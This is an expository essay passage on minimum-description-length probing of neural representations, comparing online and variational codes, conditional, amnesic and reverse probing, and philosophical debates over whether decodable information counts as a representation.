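A bell-curve prior with the same width in every direction doesn't have this problem, at least if Alice and Bob can compute the exact Bayesian code. Voita and Titov used a prior that prunes individual units, and they trained all their probes with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Both depend on the coordinates in which ELMo stores its vectors. That may be an advantage if single components of a network tend to stand for something, but otherwise a network could look better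 or worse for reasons unrelated to what it learned.

### When the online code equals the evidence

The variational and online codes seem to involve different agreements, since one needs a prior and the other a training method. In the ideal case, the two agreements are the same. The evidence is the probability that a Bayesian model gives to all the labels together, averaged over its prior. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its members, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

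$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_{1:i},\, y_{1:i-1}).$$

The left-hand side is the length of the Bayesian code. The right-hand side is the length of an online code with blocks of one label, provided that the probe makes each prediction by averaging over all possible weights, in proportion to how plausible the earlier labels make them:

$$p(y_i \mid x_{1:i},\, y_{1:i-1}) = \int p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:i-1},\, y_{1:i-1})\, d\theta.$$

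So choosing the probe with the shortest ideal online code is the same as choosing the one with the highest evidence. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) accordingly treats evidence as a special case of the prequential approach.

A probe with a single weight is enough to check this. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a word is a noun, with a uniform prior on $[0,1]$. Suppose the labels are noun, noun, verb, noun. After $a$ nouns and $b$ verbs, the averaged probability that the next word is a noun is $(a+1)/(a+b+2)$.

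| Label | Averaged probability | Bits | Expected bits if the probe draws one weight at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Noun | 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Verb | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Noun | 3/5 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| All four | 1/20 | 4.32 | 5.65 |

The evidence, computed directly, is $\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1/20$, which also gives 4.32 bits.

The last column shows one way in which practical probes depart from the ideal. A real probe predicts with one setting of its weights instead of averaging over the alternatives. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, calculate how many bits this adds if the probe draws its weights at random from the posterior distribution given the earlier labels. Each label adds the divergence between that distribution before and after the label, so the labels that change the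 distribution most add the most bits. Here the verb adds 0.64 bits and the last noun only 0.10. Using the best-fitting weight would be even worse in this example, because after two nouns it gives a noun a probability of 1, and the verb would then take infinitely many bits.

The difference per label shrinks with more data, but the total difference can still affect a comparison. For models with one weight, *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* finds that the excess of an online code that uses fitted weights is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits multiplied by the ratio of the data's actual variance to the variance predicted by the best-fitting model. If the actual variance is twice the predicted variance, the excess is twice that of a Bayesian code. If the actual variance is lower than predicted, the excess is smaller than the Bayesian code's. The two codes can therefore rank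 two wrong models differently, and probes are nearly always wrong models to some degree.

Neural probes are further from the ideal because nobody states their prior. Initialisation, early stopping and the optimiser make some weights more likely than others, and this preference acts as the prior. Lyle and colleagues build on earlier proofs that, for linear models and infinitely wide networks, gradient descent from random starting weights produces exact draws from the Bayesian distribution under certain conditions. They conjecture a similar connection for ordinary networks and report experiments that support it.

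### The best probe for each representation

If evidence can rank probes, researchers don't have to pick one probe in advance and use it on every representation. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) treat a representation and a probe together as one model. For each representation, they find the probe with the highest evidence and call that evidence the representation's inductive bias for the task. In machine learning, inductive bias usually means the assumptions that make a model favor some rules over others before it is trained on any data. A representation supplies such assumptions when it places words with the same label close together. Immer and colleagues argue that this is what people want from a pretrained network, because a suitable bias lets a model learn a task from fewer examples.

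Evidence is lower for probes that are too simple or too flexible. Linear probes can't produce the noun and verb labels in the example with two boundaries, except by luck, so they give those labels a low probability. A very flexible family of probes can produce them, but it can also produce a vast number of other labelings and has to divide its probability among them all. Each bit of difference in evidence between two models doubles the odds in favour of the one with more evidence, so if they seemed equally plausible beforehand, a 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1.

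The study covered 28 tasks. Most concerned single words (part of speech, tense, number and case) or the grammatical relation between two words, in up to six languages. Four were English sentence tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each layer had an adjustable weight decay, a penalty on large weights that works like the width of a bell-curve prior. The evidence cannot feasibly be computed exactly for such probes, so Immer and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over weights with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights.

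Random vectors never beat pretrained ones. This was a mild test, because the random vectors were drawn afresh for every occurrence of a word and so carried no information. A second baseline gave each word type a fixed random vector, which identifies the word. The study did not include an untrained network like Zhang and Bowman's, which also preserves information about the surrounding words and is harder to beat than either baseline.

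The comparison between fastText and multilingual BERT was closer. FastText had higher evidence for tense and, in Turkish, for every single-word task. BERT did better on case in the other languages and on grammatical relations in every language. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText suits Turkish because it builds a word's vector from pieces of the word, and Turkish words are made of many meaningful pieces. Both networks are old now, but the result shows that a newer, larger network can be a worse starting point for a simple property.

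Linear probes were seldom the best choice for the word-level tasks, except on random vectors, where no probe could do better than learn which label was most common. On two of the sentence tasks, linear probes were best for every representation, but the evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, so the probes may not have been using the representation. Linear probes could also overfit. With too little weight decay, a linear probe predicting German parts of speech from BERT did much better on its training words than on new ones, and its evidence fell. When Immer and colleagues gave every weight of a linear probe its own penalty, training switched off a large group of weights.

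If Alice chooses the best probe after seeing the labels, she needs extra bits to tell Bob which one she chose. For three architectures this takes less than two bits, and a penalty for each layer adds only a few numbers. With a separate penalty for every weight, she has to send as many numbers as there are weights. The maximised evidence then no longer corresponds to a message she could send, unless she also counts the bits for the penalties.

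### Linear probes, powerful probes and the trade-off

Many researchers nevertheless use only linear probes, for a reason Alain and Bengio gave in an early paper on probing. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so the layers below must produce vectors that a linear classifier can read. If a linear probe succeeds on an earlier layer, the network has already put the information into nearly the form its last layer needs. Linear probes are also easier to compare between studies, because their training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

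In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) repeat an objection to this argument: most representations aren't trained to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect them to do so. In BERT, for example, a word's position in the sentence often lies along a spiral. Immer and colleagues add that a linear probe tests only whether the boundary between the labels is linear. Linear probes also aren't always small. For ELMo and 45 tags, a linear probe has 46,080 weights, more than the roughly 40,000 that remained in Voita and Titov's pruned nonlinear probe for parts of speech at layer 1.

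At the other extreme, the most powerful probe available is the right choice for estimating mutual information, but a perfect probe would measure only the language. Pimentel and colleagues show that simplicity alone isn't a good criterion either. When they allowed only very simple linear probes, the best representation in all five languages they studied was one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. Such probes can't use much beyond the word's identity, and looking up each word's label in the training data already gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

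They propose reporting both accuracy and complexity. They train many probes on each representation and plot one quantity against the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the representation in one number, though they advise against publishing that number without the curve. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size that tends to be small when the rank is small. For probes of any kind, they measure complexity by shuffling the labels and testing how many the probe can memorise.

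With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot result may come partly from what the measure left out. Training adjusted the one-hot vectors along with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed, but the complexity penalty applied only to the probe's matrix. Alice would also have to send Bob the table of adjusted word vectors, which could easily be the longest part of her message.

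Pimentel and colleagues concluded instead that labelling words one at a time is too easy a task to reveal what BERT has learned. They tried full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the grammatical head of every word in the sentence. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, which has a very small corpus, fastText was slightly ahead (0.27 against 0.25).

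Description length makes the same trade-off at a fixed rate, one bit of rule for one bit of error. In the earlier example with 1,000 words, the probes with 20 and 100 weights would both be on the frontier, and the number of labels decides which one gives the shorter message. A frontier leaves that decision to the reader, whereas the hypervolume depends on the researcher's choice of a maximum complexity, which has no natural limit.

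Pimentel and colleagues object to description length mainly because it depends on the prior, which a researcher can always "hack" to favour a particular probe. This is true, but the frontier has a similar weakness. A researcher can choose between rank, nuclear norm and memorisation, and the choice affects which representation looks best. A prior's probabilities must at least sum to one, so favouring some probes lengthens the codes for others.

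### Does description length remove the choice?

Voita and Titov write that the probe's settings do not affect the conclusions of description-length probing, "thus no manual search for settings is required". Their results were stable across ten probe settings, but all ten probes were nonlinear and used the same optimiser. This shows that the size of such a probe matters little for the comparisons they made. The experiment did not cover linear probes, other priors or rescaled vectors, each of which can change a codelength a great deal, as the examples above show.

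Description length does remove the need to guess the right probe size beforehand. Codelengths from different probes have the same unit, so Alice can try several and use whichever gives the shortest message. Alternatively, she and Bob can average the probabilities that $K$ probes give to the whole sequence of labels, so that she doesn't have to announce a choice. The average is at least $1/K$ of the probability the best probe gives, so the message is at most $\log_2 K$ bits longer than with the best probe alone, which is 3.3 bits for ten probes.

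Li and colleagues extended this with a code that switches between probes automatically as the data grow, since a simple probe may predict best after 100 labels and a deep one after 10,000. One switch among eight probes during 10,000 labels adds about 19 bits to the code length. They applied the method to image representations on 19 datasets, with linear probes and probes of up to seven hidden layers. For recognising objects in ordinary photographs, the code mostly used linear probes or probes with one hidden layer. For tasks such as counting objects or judging distances, it usually used deeper probes. A fixed linear probe would therefore have put representations at a disadvantage on those tasks.

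The ranking of representations also partly depended on the probe. Li and colleagues compared six image networks. One, trained on labelled photographs, ranked third by linear-probe accuracy, fifth by the best accuracy of deeper probes, and last by codelength. The same two networks came first and second under all three measures, and most differences among the other four were not statistically significant.

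Researchers thus choose a set of candidate probes instead of a single probe, and adding a probe to the set takes very few bits. A broad set also makes comparisons fairer, since a representation is less likely to lose only because the one permitted probe didn't suit it. But researchers still have to decide which probes, priors and training methods to include. If a ranking stays the same when they add linear probes, change the optimiser or rotate the vectors, it probably reflects the representations. Voita and Titov varied the probe only among nonlinear ones, and didn't test changes to the optimiser or rotations of the vectors.

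### The shortest program of any kind

The broadest family of probes contains every computer program, including linear probes, deep networks and rules that nobody has thought of. The Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the representations is the length of the shortest program that reads the representations and prints the labels. Rescaling the representations barely changes this length, because multiplying the vectors by ten at the start of a program, for example, adds only a few bits.

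This measure still depends on which programming language Alice and Bob agree on. But Alice can send an interpreter along with a program written in another language, so changing the language lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter, however many labels there are. This constant becomes negligible with enough labels, but it may matter a lot with ordinary datasets. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits in each direction, a change of language can shift the difference between two representations by up to 20,000 bits, which is more than the 18,000-bit difference between Voita and Titov's variational codes for ELMo's first and second layers.

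A second obstacle is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose such a program existed and was a million bits long. Adding a few hundred bits would turn it into a program that searches all strings and prints the first one with a complexity above two million bits. This is a contradiction, because a program of little more than a million bits would print a string that no program shorter than two million bits can print. Researchers can still find upper bounds by compressing the labels with whatever method they have, but they then have to choose a probe to do the compressing.

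Even a computable version would measure something different, because it ignores how hard the shortest program is to find. As with the encrypted messages discussed earlier, encrypting the vectors would prevent any probe that researchers could train from predicting the labels, but it would lengthen the shortest program only by the key and the decryption procedure.

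## Does a short description show that the network uses the property?

Suppose a network's vectors let Alice send part-of-speech labels in few bits, whichever probe she uses. This shows that the labels can be compressed given the representation. To conclude that the network represents parts of speech and relies on them to predict words, we would also need to show two other things. The representation must carry part of speech itself, not just something correlated with it, such as the identity of the word, and the network's later layers must use that information to compute the output.

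Description length bears directly only on the first claim. The length of Alice's message depends on the representations, the labels and the code that she and Bob have agreed on, but not on the layers above the representation. If researchers replaced all the weights in those layers with random ones, the network's output would become nonsense, but the labels would take exactly as many bits to send. Codelength also doesn't depend on why the labels are predictable, so a correlate of part of speech can shorten the message just as part of speech itself can.

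### What the representation adds to the word

A representation that only identifies the word already makes part-of-speech labels compressible. Researchers usually allow for this by subtracting the score of a baseline, such as word vectors that ignore context. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that this subtraction would fail for a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words. Such a representation would score far below the baseline because few words are ambiguous, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

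Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline $B$ together with the representation $X$, and the other receives $B$ together with a vector of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, X),$$

which is the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline for probes in the family $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues note that the method would also work with description length. The difference would then be the number of further bits that the representation saves when Bob already has the baseline.

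Alice has to send Bob the labels of 1,000 words, half nouns and half verbs. *Walk* occurs 100 times, 50 times as a noun and 50 as a verb, and each of 90 other words occurs ten times, always with the same label. If Bob can only tell the words apart, Alice sends one bit for each of the 90 words and one for each occurrence of *walk*, or 190 bits. The uniform code takes 1,000 bits, so knowing the words' identities saves 810.

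Now suppose Bob has one of three representations:

- Contextual vectors put every noun on one side of a plane and every verb on the other. Describing the plane takes 50 bits, and Alice needs to send nothing else.
- Fixed word vectors separate the 90 unambiguous words in the same way, but *walk* always has the same vector. Alice sends 50 bits for the plane and 100 for the occurrences of *walk*.
- An ambiguity signal is a single number, 1 when *walk* is a noun, −1 when it is a verb, and 0 for every other word. Alice sends one bit to say which sign means "noun".

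| Representation | Bits saved on its own | Further bits saved if Bob knows the words | Further bits saved if Bob has the fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual vectors | 950 | 140 | 100 |
| Fixed word vectors | 850 | 40 | 0 |
| Ambiguity signal | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Knowing the words would have let Bob save most of the 950 bits that the contextual vectors save. The ambiguity signal adds almost as much to the fixed vectors as the contextual vectors do, although simple subtraction makes it look useless, at 711 bits worse than word identity.

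Codelengths complicate conditional probing. The fixed vectors contain no information beyond the identity of the word, but they still save a further 40 bits, because a plane is shorter to describe than a list of 90 words. Word identity is therefore the wrong baseline for a codelength meant to measure only what context contributes. The network's own context-free vectors are a better one.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to compare ELMo's two contextual layers with a baseline, its context-free layer 0. The table gives their results in bits per label.

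| Property | Simple subtraction, layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional probing, layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For parts of speech, at least half of layer 2's deficit disappears. Most of what layer 2 has lost is information that the word alone reveals, and it keeps nearly all of what context adds. The same happens in RoBERTa, where part-of-speech information seems to fade in the later layers unless the probe also gets the context-free vectors. Voita and Titov's codelengths, which likewise favour ELMo's layer 1, may partly reflect the same loss. But the smallest differences in the table mean little. For sentiment, conditional probing gives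 layer 1 a lower value than subtraction does. This could not happen with ideal probes, since a probe with both inputs can always ignore the baseline.

Conditional probing rules out only the correlates that researchers put into the baseline. The 0.2 bits that remain for part of speech could still come from the identity of the neighbouring word or the word's position in the sentence. Adding these to the baseline would help but would also lengthen the probe's input. With few labels, a longer input can make the online code longer, so the estimated saving might be too low or even negative.

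### Predicting representations from properties

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) deal with correlated properties by reversing the direction of probing. They fit a linear regression that predicts a network's vectors from a list of properties. Then they drop one group of properties, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained variance in the vectors increases. The increase is the variance that the dropped group explains and the other groups on the list cannot.

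Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT and to wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. An ordinary probe on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and with all classes weighted equally. In the reverse direction, speech sounds explained more of the vectors than speaker identity did. After they trained the model further to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for almost everything the regression could explain in the top layers, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there with above-chance accuracy.

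These results are compatible because the two kinds of probe measure different things. For example, vectors might have 100 independent components of equal variance, one of which is positive for nouns and negative for verbs. Alice can send the labels in a few bits by naming that component, but the distinction between nouns and verbs explains only 1% of the variance. A short description therefore doesn't mean that the property dominates the representation.

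For grammar, the reverse probe gives some support to the second claim. Dropping grammatical features left more variance unexplained in both BERT and wav2vec2, even when the regression still included fastText word vectors. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode grammar beyond what words alone explain. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a linear regression can't use all the information in the fastText vectors, and a part-of-speech label may supply some of what it misses about the word. Shen and colleagues also warn that a feature group's contribution depends on how many dimensions it has.

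The method is observational, as Shen and colleagues say, so it doesn't settle the third claim. Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether the network uses a component, because a later layer can put large weights on a component that hardly varies and ignore one that varies a lot.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

One way to test the third claim is to train a network on a task for which a property is useless, and then look for the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.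 They then trained probes to tell past from present on other sentences, where guessing would be right half the time.

The probes did equally well on both kinds of network. With an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. For the same network, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in similar experiments on whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so the probes could not have got these scores by memorising verbs.

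Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. On the full inference dataset, replacing these with random vectors lowered the tense probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, past-tense training and mixed training gave nearly the same probe accuracy, 63.1% and 63.8%. The automatic method for selecting past-tense sentences was imperfect, agreeing with the probing dataset's tense labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem in an experiment with artificial strings. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* later in half of the strings, chosen at random. A probe could tell whether a string contained a *c* far more often than chance, although smaller networks kept less of this information.

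They measured accuracy rather than codelength, but codelength would have led to the same conclusion. With a probe that is right 83% of the time and assigns 83% probability to each prediction, encoding the labels takes about 0.66 bits per label instead of 1. With enough labels, the saving would exceed the bits needed to describe the probe. Tense would then compress well given the network's vectors, even though tense did not help the network with its task.

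The 2026 experiments by Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest the same about much larger models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Their probes recovered almost every attribute of a scene. When the question was whether a picture contained a blue sphere, for example, the probes recovered the sphere's size and material and the colours of other objects. The final scores for "yes" and "no" mostly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. The other attributes are harder to call useless in these models, as Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge, because a general-purpose model may have to answer a different question next.

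### Removing the property

A more direct test is to remove a property from the vectors and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for BERT's final vectors, which have 768 dimensions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

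| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
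| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A linear probe found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing dependency labels also did damage, but deleting 738 random directions out of 768 was nearly as harmful, so it is less clear that BERT uses those labels.

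Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation was only about 0.09, but with six properties it would have had to reach nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant. The contrast between phrase boundaries and parts of speech is better evidence. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in this experiment. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase boundaries may have mattered a little.

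Removing a property can make the network seem to rely on it less or more than it does. If nothing changes, the final layer may still be using traces of the property that linear probes can't find, or earlier layers may already have used it. Elazar and colleagues suspect the latter for phrase boundaries. If performance drops, the deleted directions may have carried other information too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except dependency labels, for which it reached only 73.8%. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) removed less, deleting only a single small subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun or kinds of verb, and found that the repeated-probe method had less controlled effects.

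*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* combines removal with description length. The study tested the smallest version of Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's model for forecasting time series, on pure sine waves from 2 to 250 Hz. Probes classified each wave's frequency as above or below each of seven thresholds. Given the vectors from any of the model's four decoder blocks, the online code saved nearly all of the uniform code's bits. At the output layer it saved less, and accuracy ranged from 86% to 99.5% depending on the threshold. With random labels, the code saved nothing. That control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because no valid code can compress labels drawn separately for each example, whatever the vectors contain.

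The researchers then removed the distinction between high and low frequencies, changing the vectors only as much as needed to stop any linear probe from detecting it. They had the model continue each wave and compared the strongest frequency in the continuation with the wave's true frequency.

| Where the distinction was removed | Root-mean-square error, Hz |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 137.7 |
| Output layer only | 134.3 |
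| Last decoder block only | 139.9 |
| All four blocks and the output layer | 140.1 |
| Everywhere except the first block | 140.8 |

The largest increase in error was 3 Hz, or about 2%. It was statistically significant, and the study takes it as evidence that erasing the distinction impairs generation. It attributes the small effect to frequency information that remains elsewhere in the model or in nonlinear form. But the test could hardly have shown a large effect, because the unmodified model was accurate only up to about 25 Hz and broke down completely above 130 Hz. The study's benchmark for a total loss of frequency information is 145.1 Hz, the error of a model that always produces 0 Hz. A model that always produced 126 Hz would also carry no frequency information, but its error would be only about 72 Hz.

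The results from before anything was removed are more telling. With the model's vectors, Alice could tell Bob which waves were high and which were low in almost no bits, yet the model itself could not reliably continue a 100 Hz wave. Some of this failure may have built up gradually, because the model generates 64 values at a time and feeds them back in as input. Even so, the near-perfect compression did not indicate that the model would fail.

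### Does unused information count as a representation?

Machine learning researchers call any internal vector a representation. Many philosophers of cognitive science use a stricter definition, because they want representations to explain what a system does. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes an account on which representations are internal states that meet two conditions. They must have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and they must interact in internal processes that serve a task. The information about phrase boundaries in BERT's final vectors would meet the first condition but might not meet the second.

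Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this approach into three criteria for language models. The vectors must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the vectors must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding illustrates the third criterion with an invented case in which BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher who suspects that BERT mistook *waltzes* for a verb would edit the vectors until probes classified it as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then accepted the sentence, the original vectors' misrepresentation of the word would explain the mistake.

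Codelength can't distinguish the network's errors from the probe's. If a probe wrongly labels *waltzes* as a verb, the true label takes many bits to send, whether the network got the word wrong or only the probe did. Both count as errors to correct when measuring description length, but on Harding's account only the first is a fact about the network.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees that representation requires more than information, but rejects the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, since that makes claims about a model less general.

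Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about decoding, which means predicting what an animal sees or does from its brain activity. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with an experiment in which monkeys judge which way a field of dots is moving. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction. Neuroscientists say that one area, MT, represents it partly because intervening there changes the monkeys' judgements. Critics object that decoding alone, without such interventions, doesn't show that the information affects behaviour.

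A long opposing tradition bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on this view probes are directly relevant evidence, and there is no particular obstacle to language models representing the world. But the view counts too many things as representations. Baker and colleagues note that a person's heart rate would then represent excitement. By the no-gain theorem, even an untrained network would represent every property that its input determines, as long as it gives distinct inputs distinct vectors.

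Baker and colleagues separate three conceptions of representation: as information, as information in a usable format, and as information that the system actually uses. Description length fits the second, because it depends on how short a rule for extracting the label can be. Baker and colleagues don't rank the three, and some purposes need only the second. Engineers building a robotic arm controlled by brain signals first have to find out what they can decode from those signals, whether or not the brain uses it. Someone worried about privacy wants to know whether a speech model's vectors reveal who is speaking, even if the model doesn't use that information. But the second conception isn't enough to explain how a model works. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem, which interventions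 sometimes help to solve.

### What a later layer could learn to read

A defender of description length can reply that usable information and use are closely connected. If a small probe can learn to read a property from few labels, the next layer of the network could easily learn to read it too. Alain and Bengio argue for linear probes in this way, and Harding likewise treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the rest of the network might decode a property.

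This reply works best for layers added later. If researchers freeze a network and train a new layer on its vectors, the online code measures almost exactly how quickly that layer learns. The codelengths for Chronos, for example, predict that a new output layer could quickly learn to tell high waves from low ones. Researchers could test this prediction directly, and the result would matter to anyone who wanted to repair the model.

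The reply is much weaker for the layers a network already has. During training, these layers learn to use only information that lowers the loss. The networks trained on past-tense sentences had tense in an easily readable form, but using it would not have lowered their loss. The probe is also an imperfect stand-in for these layers. Voita and Titov's probe was trained on nearly a million part-of-speech labels, whereas ELMo's own layers were trained on none. Harding suggests allowing only probes that resemble what the rest of the network could compute, such as linear probes when the remaining layers are linear, but leaves open how to choose them in general.

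A long code under one family of probes doesn't show that the network ignores the property. In the earlier example, where nouns lay in the middle of a line, a linear probe didn't shorten the code at all, but a probe with a layer of two hidden units could easily have picked out the nouns.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one gives a better argument that the network uses the property. Training shortened the online code for parts of speech at ELMo's layer 1 by about a third. Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, so the shorter code probably came from changes that helped ELMo predict words. But those changes may have captured only a correlate of part of speech, or shortened the code as a by-product, and the layer that benefits may not be the next one. In networks that start from pretrained word vectors, whatever shortened the code may even have helped with a different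 task, as Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with random starting vectors suggests.

Testing for use therefore requires an intervention, but codelengths can make the intervention more informative. On Harding's account, removing a property should make every plausible probe's predictions about it less certain and leave predictions about other properties unchanged. Researchers could check both conditions by computing codelengths before and after the removal. If they successfully removed part-of-speech information, for example, encoding the part-of-speech labels should take about as many bits as it would without the representation, for both linear and nonlinear probes, and the codelengths for unrelated properties should stay the same. A codelength that remained short would prove that the removal was incomplete, but a long one would not prove that it had succeeded, as with the demographic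 attributes discussed earlier.
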